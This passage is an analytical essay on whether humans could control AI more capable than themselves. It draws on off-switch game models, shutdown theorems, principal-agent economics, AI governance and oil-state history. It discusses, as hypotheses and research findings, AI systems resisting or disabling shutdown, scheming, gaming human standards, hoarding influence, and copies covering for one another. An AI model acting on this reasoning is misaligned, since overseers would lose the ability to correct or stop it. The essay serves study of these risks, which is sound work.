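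Millions of employers manage staff more able than they are. Their example challenges the argument from the capability gap more directly than that of the mother and baby. A baby can only cry, but these employers have control in the full sense, because they can set goals, check the results and tell their staff to start again.

### LeCun's explanation

In a post described in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun pointed out that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become its boss. He argued that people seek power because of a drive to dominate, which is stronger in some than in others and has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". He expects AI to surpass people in every domain but thinks people will stay in charge because they will give AI its goals. In his view, developers will make it resemble a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

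He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had already made the biological argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Humans descend from often violent primates whose intelligence helped them gain rank and have offspring, so people tend to assume that intelligence comes with a wish to dominate. Zador and LeCun think this assumption would seem less natural to us if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. Males of both species fight over mates, which suggests to Zador and LeCun that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI never went through natural selection, so it had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

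The animals are good evidence that intelligence and dominance don't always go together. Hens are another example, since they have a strict pecking order but aren't known for being clever. But the animals don't support Zador and LeCun's further conclusion that robots will remain under human command even in the worst case.

LeCun has also said that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit", which is a stronger claim, because an agent can have no wish to give orders and still refuse to take them. Some readers objected that people had once used similar ideas to justify slavery, and LeCun answered that he did not believe in any preordained natural hierarchy. Slaveholders often mistook obedience under threat for a natural willingness to serve, and a developer could make the same mistake about an AI system that has obeyed so far.

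### Control without a drive to dominate

A hospital pharmacist who cares only about curing patients would cure more of them with a larger budget, more staff and fewer managers able to overrule her. Control is useful for almost any goal, so an agent can have a reason to seek it even if it has no wish to rule anyone.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines would have the same kind of reason to keep themselves running as Russell's coffee-fetching machine. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use his point against people who think a machine will resist being switched off only if someone programs it to preserve itself. *The shutdown problem* (2024) makes the difficulty precise with three theorems, which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or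 to cause it to be pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's power to overrule an AI as a hindrance to almost any goal the AI might have, as long as it regards that goal as settled.

The absence of a drive to dominate does not make an AI safe, because it may have other reasons to seek control, though it will not necessarily act on them. The pharmacist does not lock her managers out of the building, because she would lose her job and her patients would suffer. An agent's behavior depends on what else it wants and what it would lose by resisting. A built-in drive to submit would remove the danger if developers could produce one reliably. LeCun says that they will, but his comparison with staff doesn't show how, because employers don't design their employees.

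### Authority, trust and many copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, gives another reason why clever people do not run the world. He had once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone asked him whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel now concedes that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. (Capability, as defined at the start, avoids the problem because it compares agents with equal resources and permissions, and Stalin had the resources of a state.)

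Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, however good or bad he is at scheming. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Developers currently make AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, but Patel doubts that skill at these tasks has much to do with gaining power.

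This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power, but Patel's conclusion is less comforting. He accepts that AI systems could seek power, and he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary market competition. People might then lose control because customers and investors would prefer those firms, even if no single AI outwitted them.

One reader replied that Trevithick's weakness was a human one. A brilliant physicist and a brilliant politician may understand nothing about each other's fields, so somebody has to combine their abilities, and that person often ends up with the power. An AI could have both kinds of skill and run as thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goal, which would not need a leader to persuade them to cooperate. The copies would still need property, permissions and people's trust, so the reply weakens Patel's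 argument but does not refute it.

Staff can also acquire authority while they serve. In 1922 Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, which his rivals considered an administrative post, and he used it to appoint people who then owed their careers to him. Within a year Lenin, seriously ill, had dictated notes warning that Stalin had too much power and proposing his removal, but the other leaders kept him in the post. Many of them thought Trotsky was cleverer than Stalin, so Patel is right that cleverness did not decide the matter. But a leader who relies on her staff for appointments, information and daily decisions gives them what Patel says power consists of.

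### Why human staff defer

Suppose a finance minister overrules her chief economist, who knows far more about economics than she does. He may write a memo objecting, but he will probably carry out her decision. He wants his salary, and she can dismiss him. If he falsified the figures, he could go to prison. Several other economists would like his job and would readily point out his mistakes to her. He is also only a little more capable than she is overall, and is probably worse at winning votes.

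The economist is more able than the minister, but he is much weaker than the minister together with the courts, the police, the auditors and his own colleagues. Some of them are as good at economics as he is, so they can understand what he does. His deference therefore shows that institutions can control a person who is more able than his boss, but not that they could control an agent more able than everyone in them.

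Each of his reasons to defer would need a replacement if he were an AI. An AI draws no salary, though it might want computing power. Switching it off would be a kind of dismissal, but the threat would work only if the AI cared about staying on and could not prevent the shutdown. The threat of prison would not apply to software. Rival AI systems could expose its mistakes, unless they were copies of it with the same blind spots or had reasons to cover for it. The capability gap would also no longer be small, since the argument concerns an AI far more capable than people.

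Even among humans, these arrangements fail when staff can do harm and no longer care about the consequences. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her in 1984, although they could hardly have expected to escape. Such failures are rare enough that leaders still employ guards, but a leader with an armed guard depends on what the guard wants.

### The principal-agent model

Economists study delegation with the principal-agent model. A principal delegates a task to an agent who has somewhat different interests and knows things she cannot observe. She tries to set terms that make it in the agent's own interest to do what she wants.

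For example, a shop owner hires a manager who finds a day of hard work as unpleasant as losing $100. The shop has a good day with probability 0.8 if he works hard and 0.4 if he idles. If the owner could watch him, she could pay him $100 for working hard and nothing for idling. But she sees only whether the day was good, and she cannot fine him for bad days, so she offers a bonus for good ones. Hard work raises his chance of getting the bonus by 0.4, so the bonus has to be at least $250 to make the effort worthwhile. With a $250 bonus, he earns 0.8 × $250 = $200 a day on average. Economists call the extra $100 an agency rent, and he gets it because she cannot see how hard he works.

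The economist Robin Hanson used this literature against Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems gain influence by gaming whatever standards people apply to them, until people lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argued that this fear did not fit what economists know about agency failures. He said that agents do some harm to their principals, but rarely enough to threaten them with ruin.

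In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong replies that human agents betray their principals as far as they can get away with it, but institutions and rivals usually restrain them. Hanson's evidence therefore applies to AI only if institutions or rivals can restrain it too, which economists did not set out to study.

Carlier and Davidson (2020) concluded in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that the research is consistent with Christiano's story but provides little evidence about whether it will come true. Christiano told them that he expects AI systems to collect ordinary rents, rather than unusually large ones, for a long time and to use the resulting influence later. Economists calculate how much an agent can extract, not what he does with it afterwards, so their models would leave out a shop manager using his saved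 bonuses to buy a gun and shoot the owner.

The research is even less informative about sudden accidents, in which an AI does something disastrous that nobody had thought of. Most economists assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out such accidents. They also rarely study agents who are cleverer than their principals. After searching and consulting specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. One reader pointed out that they gave few details of the search, so there may be other such papers.

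Hanson answered that critics can always call economists' assumptions unproven. He thinks the burden of argument lies with those who say AI will be radically different from other agents. That is reasonable when the claimed difference is vague, but this one is specific. If a model assumes that the principal sees everything, the lack of disasters in it is not evidence that a principal who sees very little would be safe.

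Economists also usually assume that a court will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson think this might hold if AI is about as clever as people, or if other powerful AIs do the enforcing. They add that people would quickly notice if they could not enforce agreements with AI systems, and would stop using them. One commenter reasonably doubted this. An employer can't dismiss an embezzler until the theft is discovered, which may be years after it began, and a capable AI might keep every agreement until it no longer had to.

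Another commenter suggested that the real contract with an AI is the set of goals its developers give it. The AI would enforce that contract itself, and the danger would lie in the contract's terms. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) discusses this problem. Contracts between people almost never cover every situation, and developers cannot specify what an AI should do in every case either. Custom and the courts fill many of the gaps in human contracts. An employee told to cut costs, for example, knows without asking that he should not sell the fire extinguishers.

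Research on AI agents has begun to use the principal-agent model directly. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) treats scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, as a case of hidden information and conflicting interests. The description fits, but it may not provide a way to prevent scheming. Similarly, a shop owner may understand why her manager idles and still have no affordable way to stop him.

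### Wiener's objection

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) observed that slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent enough to help them and subservient. He thought this combination, which LeCun would later promise, was contradictory: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must often have dominated their masters' actions, and he expected the same of machines as they became more able.

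Wiener names no such philosopher, so this is a guess about history. The closest well-known case is the emperor Claudius. Ancient historians claimed that his freedmen (former slaves), especially Narcissus and Pallas, told him what to do. Those historians despised both Claudius and freedmen, so they may have exaggerated. Narcissus's power also depended on Claudius. After Claudius died in AD 54, the new regime soon drove Narcissus to suicide.

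If the stories are even partly true, though, they describe a way of losing control that LeCun's comparison leaves out. Claudius still gave the orders, and nobody disobeyed him, but he had come to rely on advice that he could not or did not check. A modern leader with much cleverer staff could look just as firmly in charge, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether she was.

Wiener had a separate worry about speed, which applies even if machines are no more intelligent than people. It does not arise between the finance minister and her economist, who think at about the same pace. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if she knows how to brake. Someone who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Checkers-playing machines could already beat their programmers after 10 to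 20 hours of training. Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but the machine may have finished its task by then.

### The off-switch game

Someone can defer to another person without being subservient. An architect who knows far more about buildings than her client will still ask him where he wants the kitchen, because she wants him to like the house and he knows how he lives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this idea as a simple game between a robot and a person.

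The robot wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can take an action straight away, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and -20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 20 = -2 on average, so the robot would do better to switch itself off. If the robot waits and the person never errs, she allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average and is the robot's best option.

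Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e. She allows a good action with probability 1 - e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 - e) - 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 - 14e

This is above 0 as long as e is below about 0.43, so the robot should defer even to someone who is wrong four times out of ten. It has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident that the action is good:

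| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | The robot defers if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | -2 | 6 - 14e | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 - 10.5e | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 - 10.1e | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 - 10e | never strictly better |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. They also give a formula for a person who does err, when the robot's beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve. The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is then

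Δ = σ²s - |μ|c

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value, and the variance σ² measures how uncertain the robot is about that value. The chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess is c, and s measures how much more likely she is to allow the action as it gets better. If the switch worked at random, s would be 0 and waiting could only do harm. The person's decision is worth waiting for because it gives the robot information about what she wants.

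This is a real reason for a more capable agent to defer to a less capable one. However skilled the architect is, she still has to learn from her client how he lives, and he can tell her without understanding load-bearing walls. But the game assumes that the robot wants what is best for the person, which is an exception the capability gap argument already allows. The game still adds to Hinton's hope for caring machines by showing how an agent that cares could also be willing to accept correction.

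The robot may not always depend on the person, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person is the only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn this elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants and then decide for itself. A very capable AI might learn a great deal about people from their messages, purchases and books. The more it learned, the fewer mistakes people would have to make for it to keep deferring to them, as the lower rows of the table show.

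Developers could try to keep the robot uncertain, but a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes worse choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. Customers would not buy an assistant that checked every small decision with them, even though it would be very safe.

### Obeying people who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler does not. Much of the later research is about the extent to which adults are in the toddler's position.

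In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that infers what a person wants from a series of her orders. They proved that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the person always gives the best order. When she makes mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of her can serve her better by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed her orders only when they were right. Wiener's remark is correct in the sense that a robot that always obeys cannot make better decisions than its owner.

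Milli and colleagues still recommend that robots err on the side of obedience, because a robot's model of people will almost certainly be wrong. A robot that doesn't know people care about privacy, for example, may take an order to close the curtains on a sunny day as a mistake and ignore it. In the simulations, robots that left out something the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, while robots that considered extra, irrelevant things obeyed more. They also found that a robot using one common method of estimating preferences gives people the benefit of the doubt by following almost any sensible first order.

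*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot has no reason to disable its switch if the person is fully rational. If she is not, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

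*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why uncertainty may not be enough. The standard proof that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises its average result and is sure that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to receive evidence that could mislead it. In complicated cases, correct updating takes so much computation that a real AI could at best approximate it.

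His other reason is that people send misleading signals, since they mumble, lie and deceive themselves. In his example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value between -10 and 90, so it is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

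The limit is so low because Rob has little to lose by booking and a lot to lose if Alice wrongly says no. Higher stakes can favour deference. If the bad outcome were worth -1,000 instead of -20 in the row of the table where the robot is 95% confident, the robot would never act without permission. It would defer if e were below about 0.16 and otherwise switch itself off. A robot is dangerous when it overlooks a disaster or greatly underestimates its probability. Neth borrows Russell's example of an AI that is confident in a plan to stop climate change, where the plan would also turn the sky permanently orange.

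Neth also points out that deferring is different from learning. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then do as it liked, it would always be willing to listen, but it might ignore her. Many bosses consult their employees in this way.

Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer if Alice's answers really are unreliable and Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was attractive because developers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly. Neth shows that they would instead have to give the AI the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard. His argument refutes a guarantee that an AI will always defer, but it does not show how often one would, and he allows that Rob might defer most of the time.

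*The Veto Variable* accepts that an AI has reason to preserve people's ability to correct it if it has well-founded uncertainty about its goal and correctly sees people as the source of that goal. The paper raises a more basic doubt about whether developers can produce such an AI, because they have to do so by training, and a disposition that appears in training may not carry over to new situations.

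### Authority that nobody can follow

People may also give an AI authority of its own instead of treating it as an employee, as governments do with the experts who run central banks. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking whether countries keep a treaty. People can suspend or dissolve the role, and must renew it regularly. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds do not come from rebellion.

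He applies six checks that people use to judge public authorities.

| Check | Question | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | fails, and better institutions would not help |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and penalise it? | depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | depends on technical progress |
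| Non-domination | Can people contest what it does, so that it has no unchecked power over them? | fails, and better institutions would not help |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of the system cope if it breaks down? | fails, but better institutions might help |

Ordinarily, a weakness in one check need not weaken the others. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together for a superintelligence, because all three require people to evaluate its decisions independently. Citizens who cannot follow its reasons also cannot tell whether its answers to a committee are honest or which of its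 decisions they should contest.

Subsidiarity fails for a different reason. If the AI does its first job better than any government could, legislatures have good reason to give it a second and then a third. Each transfer may be democratic and sensible, but together they would leave elected governments with little to decide.

Rost uses the Roman dictatorship as an example of a powerful office that people could take back. In an emergency, the Romans gave a dictator full authority for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus won his war in sixteen days and resigned. He was a very able man but no more than that, and other Romans could see that the war was over and would have made life difficult for him if he had stayed. Four centuries later Julius Caesar, who had a loyal army, became dictator for life.

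People can sometimes judge an authority by its results without following its reasoning, as passengers judge an airline by whether its planes land safely. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimacy but doubts it would work across a very large capability gap. People can't easily know how a treaty would have fared without the AI, and the AI could influence the measures they use to judge it. They might even need its help to tell whether those measures still captured what they cared about.

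Rost considers the objection that his question guarantees his result, since he applies democratic standards to an agent defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so they are not rigged to fail everything. He is right, but his result still depends mostly on his definition. He distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. A Wisconsin court faced the first, milder problem in 2016, when it allowed judges to use a risk score whose maker kept the method secret, provided they also received warnings about its limits. If a superintelligence's reasoning were only hidden in this way, better tools might reveal it, and Rost agrees that his verdict on legitimacy would then change.

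Some reasoning is also much easier to check than to produce. A person who cannot solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute, and a superintelligence might often be able to justify its decisions in a form people could verify. People may be able to check a proof or an engineering calculation this way, but probably not a judgement about which of two treaties will keep the peace for fifty years.

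## Rulers who need the people they rule

A modern state could overpower almost any one of its citizens, yet many states let those citizens sue the government, insult it and vote it out of office. Some people find this encouraging, because if governments treat citizens well out of need for them, a powerful AI that needed people might do the same.

Rulers would win almost any single fight with the people they rule, but they also need those people. Their history is therefore evidence about whether need can restrain the stronger party. It can't show what happens across a large gap in capability, because rulers are not much cleverer than the people they rule.

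### Why a ruler makes concessions

Rulers need money, work and soldiers, and the people they rule can withhold all three. Charles I of England governed without Parliament from 1629 until 1640, when he had to recall it because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. In April 1893 Belgian workers went on strike for the vote, and within about a week parliament gave it to nearly all adult men. The electorate grew from about 137,000 to 1.37 million, although richer and better-educated men got extra votes.

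Suppose a town would willingly pay its king 100 coins a year. If he sends soldiers to collect the money, the townspeople hide half of it and the soldiers cost him 30, which leaves him with 20. Willing payment is worth 80 coins more to him than force, so he gains by granting any concession that costs him less than that, such as a council with a say over spending. If his soldiers became good enough to collect 95 coins at a cost of 5, force would leave him with 90. The town could then expect no concession that cost him more than 10.

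Need can also lead a ruler to control people more tightly. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, which made labour scarce. Many English serfs left for lords who offered better terms, and serfdom gradually died out there. Lords in Poland and Prussia also needed workers, but their peasants could not easily leave, and the lords later tied them more closely to the land.

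### Votes and soldiers in Britain

When Britain went to war in August 1914, only about six in ten of its men could vote. The register for the December 1910 general election, the last before the war, held 7.7 million names, all of them men's. To qualify, a man usually had to have lived at the same address for a year, so he could lose his vote by leaving home to fight or make munitions. More than a million men had volunteered by the end of 1914, but the army needed more, and Parliament introduced conscription in January 1916.

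An election in which much of the army could not vote would have been awkward. Edward Carson, a leading Unionist, demanded votes for soldiers in 1916. The Representation of the People Act, which became law on 6 February 1918, gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to servicemen from the age of 19, and to most women over 30. The electorate rose to 21.4 million, including about 8.4 million women. The same act took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years, which suggests that Parliament saw the vote partly as a reward for service.

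A state can jail men for refusing to fight, but it still depends on their consent. It can't put a guard behind every soldier, because the guards are soldiers too. In 1917 many French units refused to attack, and the Russian army fell apart.

Military need explains the women's vote less well. Nearly a million women were making munitions by 1918, but most of them were under 30 and did not get the vote under the act. Denmark stayed neutral and gave women the vote in 1915, while France mobilised about 8 million men and did not give women the vote until 1944. Service did not always bring men the vote either. More than 350,000 Black Americans served in the war, and southern states still kept most Black citizens from voting for decades afterwards.

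The British army shrank from more than 3.5 million men at the armistice to under half a million within two years. Parliament did not take back the votes that the mass army had helped to win, and in 1928 it gave women the vote on the same terms as men. But the government still needed people's taxes and work, and might need them as soldiers again, so this is only a partial test of what happens when rulers stop needing the people they rule.

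### Governments that live off oil

Some governments earn enough from oil to need much less from their people. If the king in the example also earned 1,000 coins a year from oil, the town's taxes would still be worth collecting. But a council might claim a tenth of the oil money, which would cost him 100 coins, more than the 80 he would gain from willing payment. He would do better to refuse the council and collect the tax by force, leaving him with 1,020 coins instead of 1,000.

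Political scientists call a government that lives mainly off such income a rentier state. They use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more civil wars and less democracy. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the claim about democracy using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997.

He scored each country's government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured oil wealth as fuel exports' share of GDP. He then tested whether oil wealth predicted the score five years later, after allowing for the country's earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population, the year, and membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An increase of one standard deviation in oil wealth (a common measure of how much countries differ) went with a drop of 0.49 points. For a country as reliant on oil exports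 as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, at about 45% of GDP, the drop was 1.5 points.

Oil harmed democracy most in poor countries. By Ross's estimate, a new oilfield producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income was $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Large oil discoveries seemed to do no harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

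Exports of food and other farm products did not have oil's antidemocratic effect. This fits the idea that it matters whether rulers need their people, because farming takes many workers and most of the money goes to private growers, whereas a small workforce can run an oilfield and the government collects much of the profit.

The evidence about taxes is weaker, so a lack of taxation is at best a small part of the explanation. Governments that relied more on taxing people and companies were more democratic a year later, but the link faded when Ross looked two or three years ahead. Allowing for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. Ross also quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found that harsh taxes there had caused revolts but not pressure for democracy.

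The main dispute is whether oil causes the lack of democracy at all. A country may be undemocratic for reasons that long predate its oil industry, and comparing Saudi Arabia with Sweden can't separate those reasons from the effect of oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with its own past, a method called fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used the same approach on data going back to 1800 and found no resource curse.

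Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross think this happened because governments had begun to receive more of the oil profits. Until the 1970s, a few large international companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms.

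Ross was defending his own earlier finding, and searching old data for a turning point can produce a false one. But the result holds with fixed effects and with any turning point between 1982 and 1990. The timing also makes sense, since oil can make a ruler less dependent on his people only once he receives the revenue.

Some rulers with oil wealth still provide for their people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about AI, quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept the money. Eibl and Hertog think such rulers share their wealth when they fear revolt.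 Oman's sultan, who had come to power during a rebellion, gave Omanis clinics and schools but not the power to remove him.

### Replacing workers and soldiers with machines

Drago and Laine expect AI to affect most countries as oil affects rentier states. A government today has a financial reason to build schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. If AI did nearly all the work, tax would come mainly from the companies that made and used it, and a school would bring the government no extra revenue. They call this loss of any incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse".

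They think the effect would be stronger than the resource curse. Oil can run out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to develop other industries, but AI would not. An oil state also still needs people to staff its ministries and serve in its army, and AI could eventually do both.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money for warning signs. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. Norway is an odd example, though, because it is one of the best-governed countries in the world.

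*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), published a few months earlier, makes a broader argument that covers culture and the economy as well as the state. It points out that people influence governments deliberately, by voting, and also without trying to, because governments cannot run without them. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

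Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated police and armies to remove much of this check. Better surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it starts.

People could lose their influence in this way even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. The capability-gap argument concerns machines that would not take orders, but here people lose influence because obedient machines are better workers and soldiers. Leaders who wanted to keep people in these jobs would also risk falling behind rival states that used machines instead.

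Drago and Laine draw on research by the political scientist Morgan MacInnes and colleagues to find a precedent in the Bronze Age. Bronze was scarce, so only an elite of charioteers could have the best weapons. Iron later made it possible to arm large infantries, and power spread more widely. An army of machines that only a rich state could build would be more like bronze. Drago and Laine allow that cheap drones could help a small force beat an established army, which might make them more like iron, but they also think drones could make armed uprisings hopeless.

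### Whether rights outlast the need for people

A government with an incentive to neglect people will not necessarily do so, and Drago and Laine accept that institutions are slow to change. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that a vote is attractive mainly because it is harder to take back than a promise. An elite that fears revolution can promise to spend more on the poor, but everyone knows it may break that promise once the danger has passed, so offering the vote is more convincing.

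This is a good reason to expect voting rights to survive for a while after people lose their leverage. But the vote is hard to take back partly because people would resist, and a government with automated police might no longer fear their resistance.

Pensioners, for example, keep their influence without being needed. They do little paid work and no fighting, and they often receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians in most democracies try hard not to upset them. Their votes matter a great deal, but they also have working relatives, and most workers expect to grow old. A government that did not need the relatives or the workers either might not be as considerate.

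When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, and it put much of the income into a public fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They argue that few states are as well governed as Norway. Even so, the study's finding should reassure people in established democracies more than Drago and Laine allow.

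But Norway still gets about 70% of its government revenue from other sources, and Norwegians still staff its courts, police and army. Norway shows that good institutions can survive when a government needs its people somewhat less, but no country has tested them under a government that hardly needs its people.

A democratic government could also tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would reverse the old relationship in which the government depends on its citizens for taxes. Citizens would instead depend on the government for their income. They might live well, but they would have little besides their votes to bargain with if the government cut the payments.

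Tabarrok hopes that people will own the AI systems, which would give them an income that did not come from the state. Kulveit and colleagues answer with an example from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families still stayed rich for generations after they stopped running the country, partly because courts kept enforcing their title to the land. Owners of AI would need the same protection.

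Governments could try to build respect for the law into the machines that enforce it. Police robots that refused every illegal order would be a better safeguard than human officers, who sometimes obey such orders. Success would depend on the dispositions developers managed to give the machines and on who was allowed to change those dispositions.

### Who needs whom

Both optimists and pessimists about AI can appeal to this history, because they have different dependences in mind.

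| Case | What the stronger side needs | What the weaker side can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Britain in 1917 | its citizens | military service, work and taxes |
| A state that lives off oil | oil, buyers and a small workforce | very little |
| A state with automated work and defence | AI systems and the companies that run them | votes, while elections still count |
| An AI that cannot maintain its own hardware | people to make chips, supply power and do repairs | that work |
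| An AI that can maintain itself | nothing from people | nothing it needs |

Someone who says that AI will have to treat people well because it needs them is comparing AI to the British government in 1917. Drago and Laine worry about governments and companies that need AI and no longer need most people. Kulveit and colleagues share that worry and also think power could pass from those governments and companies to the AI systems themselves.

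A state that no longer needed its people would still be a danger to them even if AI systems needed some of them. AI systems might depend on a few skilled workers while governments had little use for everyone else. Those workers would have leverage, but it would do little for other people, just as an oil state's good reason to keep its drilling engineers happy does little for the rest of its population.

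## Weaker animals and people who act together

One objection to the argument from the capability gap is that it compares one agent with another. Weaker agents can combine, so rank does not simply follow individual ability. A Belgian who went on strike alone in 1893 would have lost his job and won nothing, but parliament gave way when a large part of the workforce stopped work at once.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person has strength enough to kill the strongest, either by "secret machination" or by joining with others in the same danger. Nobody is therefore strong enough to safely ignore everyone else. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, because practical judgement comes from experience, and people gain equal amounts of it in equal time. That reasoning doesn't extend to an AI system with thousands of copies,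 which could pool more experience in a day than a person gets in a lifetime.

Hobbes also saw that numbers alone are not enough. He wrote that how many allies people need depends on the enemy they fear, and that even a great number cannot defend themselves if each follows his own wants and beliefs.

Research on animals and small human societies gives a better idea of when weaker individuals succeed by combining. It tests the second premise, although it wasn't about AI, because it shows what happens to strong individuals when weaker ones have allies.

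### Dominance and leverage in primates

The anthropologist Rebecca Lewis distinguishes two sources of power in primates, dominance and leverage. Dominance rests on force, which can be an animal's own fighting ability or the support of allies, so she counts coalitions as a form of dominance. Leverage can come from special knowledge, such as a cook's unwritten recipe, or from control over mating. For example, the female fossa, a cat-like predator from Madagascar, has leverage when she mates high in a tree, where males have trouble reaching her.

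Lewis, Kirk and Gosselin-Ildari (2023), in *Evolutionary Patterns of Intersexual Power*, tested the common assumption that male power is the default among primates. According to UT Austin's *Male power over females is not the default social dynamic in primates* (2024), they found that males were likely to hold power in species where males are larger and have longer canine teeth than females. Females may gain power when males want more mating partners than are available, particularly if the sexes are close in size.

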